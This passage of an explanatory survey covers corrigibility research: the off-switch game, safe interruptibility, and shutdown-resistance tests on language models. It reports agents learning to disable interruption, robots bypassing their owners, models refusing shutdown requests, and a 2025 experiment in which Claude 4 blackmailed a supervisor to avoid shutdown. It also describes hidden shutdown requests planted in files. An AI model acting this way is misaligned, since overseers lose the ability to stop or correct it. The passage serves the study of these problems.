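The general proof treats the good and bad cases separately. If the papers are rubbish, the owner lets the robot go ahead, so waiting earns the same 10 as acting and more than switching off. If she needs them, she stops the robot, so waiting earns the same 0 as switching off and more than acting. Since waiting is at least as good as the alternatives in both cases, it is at least as good on average, whatever probability the robot gives each case.

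Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for any belief about U, provided the human is rational. They also showed that waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The incentive to wait equals the smaller of the expected loss the human prevents (here 0.4 × 10 = 4) and the expected gain she allows (here 6). The result is related to a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information never has a negative expected value.

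The argument fails if the owner's decision has nothing to do with U. If she flips a coin, the robot gets to proceed half the time, so waiting is worth 1 and the robot would do better to act. The argument also fails if the shutdown would come from a bolt of lightning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case with the indifference results of 2015. The robot has a positive reason to wait when the person pressing the switch knows U, but it can at best be indifferent to a random press.

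The incentive also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. Suppose its belief about U follows a normal distribution with a mean of 2. The incentive to wait for a rational human is about 3.1 if the standard deviation is 10, but about 0.17 if it is 2. At complete certainty the incentive is zero, and waiting is worse than acting if there is any chance that the human will make the wrong choice.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot and its owner had the highest average payoff when the robot was exactly as uncertain about the owner's wishes as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but made it less useful because it was less able to tell which action to propose. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

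### Humans who make mistakes

If the owner judges correctly with probability p, waiting earns 10 when the papers are rubbish and she correctly approves, and loses 10 when she needs them and wrongly approves. The expected value of waiting is therefore 10qp − 10(1 − q)(1 − p) = 10(p + q − 1). The expected value of acting is 10(2q − 1), which is lower by 10(p − q), so waiting is better only if p is greater than q.

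| Robot's confidence q | Act at once | Wait, owner always right | Wait, owner right 95% of the time | Wait, owner right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 7.9 |

When the robot is 60% sure, even a fairly careless owner is worth consulting, but when it is 99% sure, she has to be right more than 99% of the time for consulting her to be worthwhile. Even a perfect owner then adds only 0.1 to the expected payoff.

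Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes keep the switch out of a person's reach. They imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows it should drive there safely, and the toddler can't tell whether anything is wrong with its driving. With q at 0.99 and a toddler who is right half the time, handing over the switch would cut the expected payoff from 9.8 to 4.9. Withholding the switch is sensible here, but the same calculation would lead a sufficiently confident robot to override a competent adult.

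The original paper mostly studies a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. She lets an action proceed with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. At β = 5, she is right about 88% of the time when 10 points are at stake, but only 55% of the time when one point is. If the robot's belief is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to wait is

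Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how quickly her probability of approving rises as the action improves, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her judgment, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumptions of a normal distribution and a particular pattern of human mistakes. They showed that the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the probabilities that the human judges correctly when it is good and when it is bad. For example, deferring to a human who approves everything has the same expected value for the robot as acting alone.

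Their formula also shows that the 99% threshold depends on equal stakes. Suppose the robot is 99% sure the papers are rubbish, but the harm from throwing out papers she needs is 100 instead of 10. Waiting then beats acting if she is right more than about 91% of the time. If the harm is 1,000, she only has to be right slightly more than half the time. A confident robot can therefore still have good reason to ask before acting, as long as it recognizes that the action could be disastrous.

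*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) presents a related model. In each round, a human gives a robot an order, and the robot decides whether to obey, using what it has learned about her preferences from all her orders so far. The paper proves that the best robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, and that the two behave identically only if the human never errs. In simulations with ten actions and ten features that she might care about, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right by her own preferences. When she was less reliable, the robot took longer to learn what she wanted but eventually gained more by disobeying.

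The Berkeley group didn't consider a robot's disobedience a failure in itself. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether ignoring a shutdown command from someone who makes mistakes is "a feature" or "a bug". Which one it is depends on whether the robot is right about who is mistaken.

### When the robot is wrong about what it knows

Suppose the household robot is 99% sure that the papers are rubbish, but its evidence justifies only 60% confidence. Its owner is right 95% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so it throws the papers out. At 60%, acting is worth only 2 and waiting 5.5, so the robot's overconfidence loses its owner 3.5 in expected value even though it is trying to serve her.

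Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* develops this objection with an example of a programming error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the human's preferences. In 10% of cases, the robot's reward function contains a wrong sign, so it calculates the −50 as 54. It then prefers the risky action whatever it believes about the human's preferences, and no order from her can change its choice. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the action is worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the arrangement has a negative expected value.

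Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to respond. Carey then considers a robot hard-coded to shut down when told. The human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gets her 1 in the 90% of cases where the robot works and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which the switch is never used, it does so, and the human suffers the loss again.

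The 2016 theorem doesn't cover Carey's robot because it assumes that the robot has the right beliefs about U given what it has seen. Defenders could reply that a robot should also be uncertain about whether its reward function contains errors. Carey argues that it would then need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. In practice, its designers would use shortcuts, any of which could contain a mistake. He would rather have shutdown depend on one small module that engineers can check than on the correctness of the robot's entire prior and reward function. The engineering argument is persuasive because a switch is most useful when something else has gone wrong, but his own example shows that a sound module isn't enough if the robot can avoid it.

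Milli and colleagues recommend giving robots a model with too many features rather than too few. They found that if the model leaves out something the human cares about, the robot obeys too little, because it treats an order as a mistake when no preferences in its model would make the order sensible. It may then do worse than a robot that always obeys. If the model includes extra things the human doesn't care about, the robot obeys more than it should but still does better than one that always obeys.

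They also suggest a way to detect missing features. A robot that infers the human's preferences by choosing those that make her orders most likely should almost always obey her first order, because no earlier order contradicts it. If the robot finds that it wouldn't obey, its model is probably missing something, and it should defer more. They conclude that robots should err toward obedience for now, because "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret".

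### Costly answers and repeated play

The original game is played once, and the robot loses nothing by asking the human. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) examined both assumptions, along with human rationality, and found that small changes to any of the three can produce a robot that resists correction.

If interrupting the owner loses the pair c points, the robot that is 60% sure about the papers will wait for a perfect owner only if c is below 4. At 99%, it will act alone if c is above 0.1. The more an owner dislikes being asked for permission, the higher c is, and the more likely the robot is to act without asking.

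Repeated play makes a larger difference, because the robot remembers the owner's answers. Suppose the same kind of papers pile up every week, and the owner is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes from week to week. In the first week, waiting is worth 5 and acting is worth 2, so the robot waits. If she approves, the probability that such papers are rubbish rises, by Bayes' rule, from 0.6 to 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93. In the second week, acting is worth about 8.6 and waiting about 8.3, so the robot acts without waiting for her answer.

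If she objected in the second week, the probability would fall back to 0.6, and the robot would still expect 2 from throwing the papers out and 0 from leaving them. It could count her objection as evidence and still throw the papers out. In the off-switch game, waiting also lets her decide the outcome, and after one approval the robot already expects to do better by deciding for itself.

Freedman and Gleave describe a class of "near-corrigible" behavior that may still protect against the worst outcomes, and they suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. This fits the earlier calculation with unequal stakes, in which the robot had more reason to ask as the possible loss grew.

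### Fully updated deference

The best-known objection to the uncertainty approach is Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. It considers an AI that accepts shutdown because people know something about its ideal goal that it doesn't. Such an AI would do even better to observe people, learn everything they can teach it about the goal, and then pursue the goal without them. Once it has "fully updated", it has no further reason to defer.

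Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged part of this in 2016, noting that the press of the switch is the robot's only source of information in their game. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, get information elsewhere and then decide for itself whether to act.

Some defenders of the approach reply that this isn't a fault. They argue that a robot that has correctly learned what people want has no reason to keep accepting corrections from people who are wrong more often than it is, and that requiring it to defer forever would mean requiring a rational agent to ignore its own evidence. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give this reply some formal support. They prove that an agent in a CIRL game will always shut down when an attentive human would ask it to, provided that the agent has learned the hidden facts that determine her payoff, knows everything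 she has observed, and can shut itself down, and that she doesn't request shutdown when continuing would be better. Under these conditions, the agent is no longer uncertain about her goals, and it shuts down because it agrees with her.

The first condition is the difficulty, because critics want an off switch in case the learning goes wrong, and an agent that has confidently learned the wrong goal will also stop deferring. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which presents the objection as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to the Berkeley center. His imaginary AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. It is unsure which color that is and is willing to learn, but it is certain that it should make paperclips.

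Another reply is that the robot may never become certain, since many reward functions fit the same behavior however long it watches. But lasting uncertainty gives the robot a reason to wait for its owner's decision only if her use of the switch could reduce that uncertainty. For example, two reward functions may both fit how she has handled every pile of papers so far but predict different reactions to the robot handling her late father's letters. Her reaction would then help the robot learn which is right. If both predict the same reaction, her decision gives the robot no information about which is right.

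Both sides accept that a robot in the game defers only while the human's judgment can improve on the robot's. They disagree about whether engineers can make the learning reliable enough for this conditional deference to be safe. The objection does show that uncertainty is not a permanent safeguard against bad value learning, because a mistake in the learning can also remove the uncertainty.

### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

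The original game also assumes that the human knows exactly what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) dropped this assumption. In this version, the human and the AI each see part of the situation, and the AI may do better by bypassing the human, even if she is perfectly rational. All six authors, including Russell, were at the Berkeley center.

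Their main example involves deleting files. The human's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI obtains code that works on only one version, equally likely to be either, and only the AI knows which. The table gives the payoff for running the code, and not running it earns 0.

| Human's system | Legacy code (made for 1.0) | Modern code (made for 2.0) |
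|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits. On version 1.0, the human faces an even chance of +3 or −5, so she stops it. On version 2.0, she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, so she lets it proceed. The average over the four equally likely cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

If the AI runs legacy code immediately and asks for approval only when it has modern code, the human can infer that any request concerns modern code. She then stops it on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. The pair earns an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which is the best they can do, and the AI bypasses her half the time.

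This problem disappears if the human knows everything the AI knows, even if neither knows the whole situation, because there is then always a best pair of policies in which the AI defers every time. If instead the AI knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information does not always make the AI defer more.

In a variant of the file example, the system can be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the human sees only the first digit, the best AI always waits, and the pair's average payoff is 1. If she sees the full version number, the best AI waits for one type of code and runs the other without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. Her extra knowledge allows a better plan, which happens to involve fewer requests. Letting the AI send her a limited number of messages can also make it defer less, although it can always defer if it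 can tell her everything it has seen.

These policies earn the most by the human's own payoffs, but Garber and colleagues argue that an AI that avoids shutdown to maximize those payoffs could still do harm, because a payoff function may not capture everything people want. They leave open how often examples like theirs arise in practice. Still, the file example shows that a designer can't ensure deference just by making the human rational and having the AI share her payoffs.

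Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes up the problem of the off-switch game but replaces the original remedy, which relied on uncertainty alone. It gives an agent five separate utility functions, covering deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. These are ranked in strict order of priority, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in one round of the partially observable game and describes this as part of the first complete formal solution. He also proves that no agent that maximizes a single reward can meet all five requirements of 2015 across a broad class of environments in which it can shut itself down or tamper with its reward. Engineers would still have to build an agent that actually has the priorities his proof assumes.

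### Where the uncertainty would come from

In the 2016 game, the robot starts with a belief about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) added a stage in which the robot forms that belief from data. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to another player, who then acts on it. Here the human's message is a list of her choices.

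In their example, a robot learns how much butter someone likes in her risotto. She tells it that she prefers 6.5 units to 3.5, 7 to 5, and so on. The robot uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates how much she likes each amount and how uncertain each estimate is. It then proposes a new recipe and can make it at once, stick with the old one or let her decide. If she never errs, letting her decide is never worse than the alternatives. If she sometimes errs, it can be the best choice only if the robot is uncertain, which agrees with the 2016 results. When communication lowers the payoff, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a human who never errs.

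Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 somewhat unreliable choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that represented their uncertainty deferred in some cases, and three methods of calculating that uncertainty gave broadly similar results. The researchers conclude that designers shouldn't build AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty.

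This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The simulation confirms a theorem, since the robot without a measure of uncertainty has no reason to ask, but it doesn't show that a robot with one will ask at the right times. The paper also counts every failure to defer as disabling the switch, although a robot that cooks without asking may still stop when told to. And it assumes that the human and the robot share the same correct starting beliefs, which it describes as unlikely in real applications.

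The off-switch game shows that a robot has a reason to leave its off switch under human control if three conditions hold: it wants what the human wants, it has accurate beliefs about how little it knows, and the human's judgment can improve on the robot's. The robot then needs no special rule about switches. This was an advance on the 2015 designs, which could at best make a robot indifferent to being switched off.

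Like CIRL, the game assumes a robot built to pursue the human's payoff, and its theorems don't explain how training could give the robot the right uncertainty. In each version, the researchers choose what the robot might be uncertain about. Even AssistanceZero learned its user's wishes only within a set of house plans that its designers had defined. Nobody has a comparable list of everything people might want from a general-purpose assistant, and a system can't be usefully unsure about a possibility it never considers.

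Benavoli and colleagues propose looking for starting beliefs that favor a robot deferring when the stakes are high. Designers who choose such beliefs for safety would face the trade-off that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in 2016, because a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants also gets less done.

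## Safe interruptibility

A learning agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't change the behavior it eventually learns. In *Safely interruptible agents*, Orseau and Armstrong studied how to keep an agent from learning to avoid or seek interruptions. Their agent, simpler than the robot in the off-switch game, learned by trial and error while people repeatedly interrupted it. They assumed that the designer had already written the correct reward function, so the only danger was that the interruptions would distort what the agent learned.

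### The warehouse robot

"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) describes a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse, which earns 0.6, or go outside and carry in a box, which is more important and earns 1. However, it rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to get outside, a trip is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside and sort boxes.

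The robot has learned correctly from its experience. But it treats the person as part of the world, like the rain, while the designer considers the person's intervention external to the task.

Deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's training data is an obvious remedy, but Armstrong warned in a Future of Humanity Institute announcement that such deletions can change an agent's behavior in unfortunate ways. Suppose an operator steps in whenever a robot slips near a cliff. If the designer deletes those runs, only the runs without a slip remain, and the cliff path looks safer than it is.

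### Interruption as a change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong left the robot's observations and rewards alone and changed its actions. During an interruption, the robot temporarily follows a different policy, as if it had decided by itself to go back inside. Their scheme has three parts:

- a function I, which determines from the history so far whether to call for an interruption, for example because an operator has sent a signal;
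- an interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ, such as "stop moving" or "go back inside";
- a number θₜ between 0 and 1, the probability that the agent obeys such a call at step t.

An agent whose own policy is π then chooses its actions from the mixture

θₜI·πᴵᴺᵀ + (1 − θₜI)·π

The probability θₜ that the agent obeys an interruption is part of its design and does not depend on how often people press the button. It has to start below 1 because an agent that always obeys may never find out what else it could do in the situations where people interrupt it. It then has to rise toward 1 so that the agent eventually obeys almost every time.

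One schedule that works is θₜ = 1 − c/log t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is 1, the agent ignores the button on about one step in 7 after a thousand steps, and on one in 14 after a million. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows the agent's exploration. This tradeoff is awkward because an untrained robot is the most likely to need an emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θₜ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

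"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines a policy π as safely interruptible if, for every possible I and πᴵᴺᵀ, some sequence θₜ rising to 1 lets π become optimal in the long run. "Optimal" means as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions, starting from the situations that the interrupted agent has reached. The strong version of the definition requires the shortfall from that best policy to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires only that the shortfall's average over time does so.

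### A two-state example

A small example with a discount factor of 0.5 shows how an agent can fail this definition while maximizing its reward correctly. In the first state, action a earns 1 and leads to the second state, while action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent in the first. In the second state, a earns 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which earns 0 there.

Without interruptions, the agent should always take a, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2 in total. Suppose an interruption occurs in the second state half the time. The first step still earns 1. The second earns 0.5 on average, which discounting reduces to 0.25. All later steps together add at most 0.5, so the total is at most 1.75. Taking b in the first state forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8.

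An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore stays in the loop worth 1.8. It never enters the second state again, so it is no longer interrupted. Its behavior remains worth 0.2 less than the best uninterrupted policy, so it fails even the weak version of the definition. A safely interruptible agent would keep taking action a, even though a is worth less while the interruptions last.

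### Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether an agent ends up in the loop depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate toward a target, which they calculate from the reward r and the next state s′:

- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions available in s′.
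- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it learns the value of the best policy while following another. When an interruption forces b in the second state, Q-learning still bases that state's value on its best action, a. Its estimates for the first state settle at 2 for a and 1.9 for b (0.9 immediately, plus 1 from following the best policy afterward), so it continues to prefer a however often people interrupt.

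Sarsa learns the value of what the agent actually does, including under interruption. Its target contains the forced action half the time, so its estimate for *a* settles at 1.75 or less. The loop is worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns to stay in it.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense and that Sarsa isn't safely interruptible even in the weak sense. They also proved that Sarsa can be made safely interruptible with a small change, which is to compute its target using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption forced. The positive results require bounded rewards, a finite number of states that can all be reached from one another, and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, but otherwise come to choose the action it rates best. They couldn't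 say whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, are as easy to fix.

### Idealized agents

Q-learning and Sarsa need a fairly simple world, so Orseau and Armstrong studied idealized agents that no computer could run to find out whether a far more capable agent could be safely interruptible. They rejected the best known of these, AIXI, because its behavior depends on the probabilities it starts with, and it may never become optimal without extra exploration. They instead chose an agent that Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter described in 2011. It goes through a list of possible worlds, acts on the first one that fits everything it has seen, and occasionally explores at random for a while.

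The original agent begins such an exploration with probability 1/t at step t. At that rate, θₜ could rise only as fast as 1 − 1/log(log t), which is about 0.62 after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong made the agent explore more often, with probability roughly 1/(2√t), so that θₜ reaches about 0.93 after the same number of steps. They proved that this version is safely interruptible in the weak sense in every deterministic, computable world. They presented it as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown to protect its reward.

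### The "big red button"

The paper calls the operator's control "the big red button", and newspapers reported that Google had built a button to stop dangerous AI. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) called this description misleading and pointed out that the technical challenge is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid the use of a kill switch, not installing one.

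The press accounts also overstated how general the result was. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which Armstrong was also affiliated, announced the paper as an attempt to formalize one piece of corrigibility. The 2016 paper concerns operators who override an agent's actions, whereas the 2015 work on indifference concerned programmers who change its goals.

The theorems' main limit is that they deal with bias in learning and don't cover an agent that plans around its overseers. In *Interruptibility*, a wiki entry last edited in February 2017, Yudkowsky notes that the method only changes what happens after an actual interruption. An agent that foresaw being switched off would have a reason to resist before its first interruption. If it knew about the code that made it interruptible, it would also have no reason to keep that code.

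The theorem about idealized agents does not answer this objection, even though the agent it describes plans ahead. That agent's models only predict what it will observe after each action, and an interruption replaces the action, so the agent never plans for someone overriding it. A real system, however, runs on a computer inside the world it is modeling, and a capable one could learn about the computer and the operator.

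An agent that acts as if no interruption will come also won't prepare for one. If people switch a robot off every night at two, it should put down whatever it is carrying beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledged this problem and thought that scheduled interruptions might require a completely different solution.

### Several learners

El Mhamdi and colleagues showed that the definition also fails when several agents learn side by side. In their example, Adam's self-driving car is ahead of Bob's on a road too narrow for passing. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose some for following too closely. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car learns to tailgate because the penalty is smaller than the reward it loses when Adam brakes. Adam is then afraid to brake even when it snows and he needs to slow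 down.

Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm wouldn't solve this, because Bob's car learns from interruptions to Adam's. The 2016 definition compares an agent with the best policy for its environment. In a group, the best policy for one agent depends on the policies of the others, and the agents may never settle on fixed policies.

El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore defined dynamic safe interruptibility by how agents learn, without reference to an optimal result. The first condition is that interruptions must leave the agents able to try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often. The second is that, given the current state, actions and estimates, an agent's next estimates must not depend on the probability of interruption. Q-learning satisfies the second condition if each agent can see what all the others do. If agents see only their own actions, they can violate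 it even in a game with a single state. The researchers proved that these agents can meet the definition if they can detect interruptions and remove the affected observations before learning. This work clearly descends from the 2016 paper, since it reuses the interruption scheme and the repaired version of Sarsa.

### An off switch on a grid

DeepMind tested the prediction about learning algorithms a year after the paper. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which Orseau co-wrote, introduced a set of small environments for testing safety properties. In one, an agent crosses a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. Its route passes over a tile that stops it half the time. When stopped, it stays there losing points until the episode ends. The agent can first take a detour to a button that disables the interruption.

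The researchers trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which learns on-policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored it, as the 2016 theory predicted, but only after a small change to the program made Rainbow learn from the action that the interruption forced instead of the one it had proposed.

The test covers one tiny world and two algorithms, and Leike and colleagues describe their measure of success as an imperfect approximation of the 2016 definition. They scored agents only on the episodes without an interruption, a method that fails if an agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted.

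Another of their environments shows a disadvantage of off-policy learning. An agent on its way to a gold coin worth 50 can drink a flask of whisky worth 5, after which 90% of its moves are random exploration. Rainbow drank the whisky because its value estimates assumed it could still walk straight to the gold afterwards. A version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update rule learned to avoid the flask. Q-learning ignores forced actions whether they come from an operator or from the agent's own impairment, but a designer may want it to ignore only the operator's.

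### Incomplete preferences

Later proposals deal with agents that do foresee being switched off. Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proves that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when doing so requires a sacrifice. One of the theorems, which Thorstad sets out, concerns an agent that cares only about the resulting outcomes, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press.

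Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A request from a person is evidence that continuing to run would do harm, as in the off-switch game, and it may reverse the agent's preference. The objection holds only if the agent cares about the harm, and Thorstad argues that anyone predicting catastrophe must show that it wouldn't care.

Thornley's remedy is to give the agent incomplete preferences, so that it can prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long. This differs from indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between a short run and a long one would prefer the long one if it came with a single extra coin. An agent with no preference between them still has none when the coin is added, so it has no reason to give anything up for a longer run.

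Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents on small grids to choose at random between a shorter and a longer game and to collect as many coins as they could in the time available. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that choosing at random makes them less useful. If the short game offers one coin and the long one ten, such an agent averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would get ten. He calls the difference a safety tax and doubts that the danger justifies it. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning. They set out to build an agent that won't extend its own run, so the disagreement is mainly about how likely other agents are to resist shutdown.

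*Human Control* counts a shutdown problem as solved if the human's expected utility isn't negative. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes an assistance game in which the human's message includes a shutdown instruction that the robot can block or cause. Like Thornley's work, it looks for an agent that does neither. The 2016 paper had the same aim, but these later proposals rely on preferences and utilities instead of its test of what an agent learns in the long run.

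### Shutdown tests on language models

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models stop when told to. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen models usually resisted shutdown. Thorstad reports that adding an instruction to comply reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

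Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance in the same setting to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main task, which would explain why clearer instructions eliminated the resistance. Thorstad adds that most of the thirteen models caused little concern and that no serious harm was at stake. These are good reasons not to infer a drive for self-preservation, but an operator in an emergency needs the system to stop regardless of why it is continuing, and may not have time to word the request carefully.

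A much larger test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026), appeared in October 2026. *ShutdownMod* cut off recordings of AI agents at work, inserted a shutdown request and observed what a model did next. It tested seven models on 150 software tasks and sessions, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from the authorized operator.

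The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (a set of programming problems), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The researchers also ran the first two sets without the signature check, using a single point in each task. In another test, they hid unauthorized shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during their work. The correct response was to keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

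| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without it | Wrongly stopped by a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

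Without the check, the models that complied most with real requests also tended to be the easiest to stop with false ones. Some apparent resistance is therefore reasonable suspicion, which a single compliance rate can't distinguish from real resistance. Orseau and Armstrong had avoided this problem by assumption. They wanted people to be able to interrupt an agent only in ways its designers had specified, such as with a digitally signed message.

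In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was valid, so doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the failures. The reasons models gave included unfinished work and the priority of the task, although Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons don't establish motives. In about half of the failures on SWE-bench, the model gave no reason.

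The test begins when the request arrives, so an agent that had manipulated its operator into never sending one would count as fully compliant. A 2025 Anthropic experiment, which Thorstad also describes, came closer to that case. Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. Yudkowsky had said that the 2016 method doesn't address this kind of planning.

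None of these tests measures safe interruptibility as the 2016 paper defines it. Biyani and colleagues cite the paper as related work, but their models do not learn from the requests. To test the property, researchers would have to train copies of a model with and without interruptions and compare how the copies behave afterwards. The 2016 theorems are little help in predicting the result, because reinforcement learning for language models mostly adjusts the policy directly, a case Orseau and Armstrong left open.

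The word "interruptibility" has also entered legal writing. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses it for the power to halt a running system and cites the 2016 paper in a footnote. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements about stopping in seven. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or a similar procedure. Orseau and Armstrong assumed a working button, whereas the Act requires one, so the shared vocabulary is not evidence that their paper influenced the law.

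## Inverse reward design

Inverse reward design (IRD) is the problem of working out what a designer wants from the reward function she wrote and the situations she wrote it for. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assumed that the designer's reward function is often wrong, whereas Orseau and Armstrong had assumed it was correct. They argued that a robot should treat a reward function as evidence of what its designer wants, and that this evidence is reliable only in the kinds of situation she had in mind.

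"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward function that favors short routes and keeps the robot off the grass. It works well on her training map. Elsewhere, the robot encounters lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward function doesn't penalize lava, so a robot that takes the function literally drives straight into it.

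The off-switch game left open where a robot's uncertainty about people's wishes would come from. Inverse reward design derives this uncertainty from the robot's existing reward function and its record of where the designer tried that function out.

### Interpreting a reward function in context

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe IRD as pragmatic interpretation applied to rewards. Linguists use this term for working out what a speaker meant by considering what else they could have said. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. In IRD, Alice is the speaker and her reward function is the utterance. She chose it for its effect on a robot that would take it literally in the training environment, so a better robot can infer what she wanted from her choice.

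This requires an assumption about how designers choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a given proxy reward the more true reward it produces in the training environment. If w* stands for the weights in the true reward function and w̃ for those in the proxy, the probability that she writes w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*) = exp(β w*ᵀφ̃) / Z(w*)

Here φ̃ lists the features the robot encounters on average when it follows the proxy in training, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. The product w*ᵀφ̃ is the true value of that behavior, and β measures how reliably the designer chooses a proxy that leads to high true value. Z(w*) adds up the same exponential for every proxy she could have written, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to turn these probabilities into a belief about w*.

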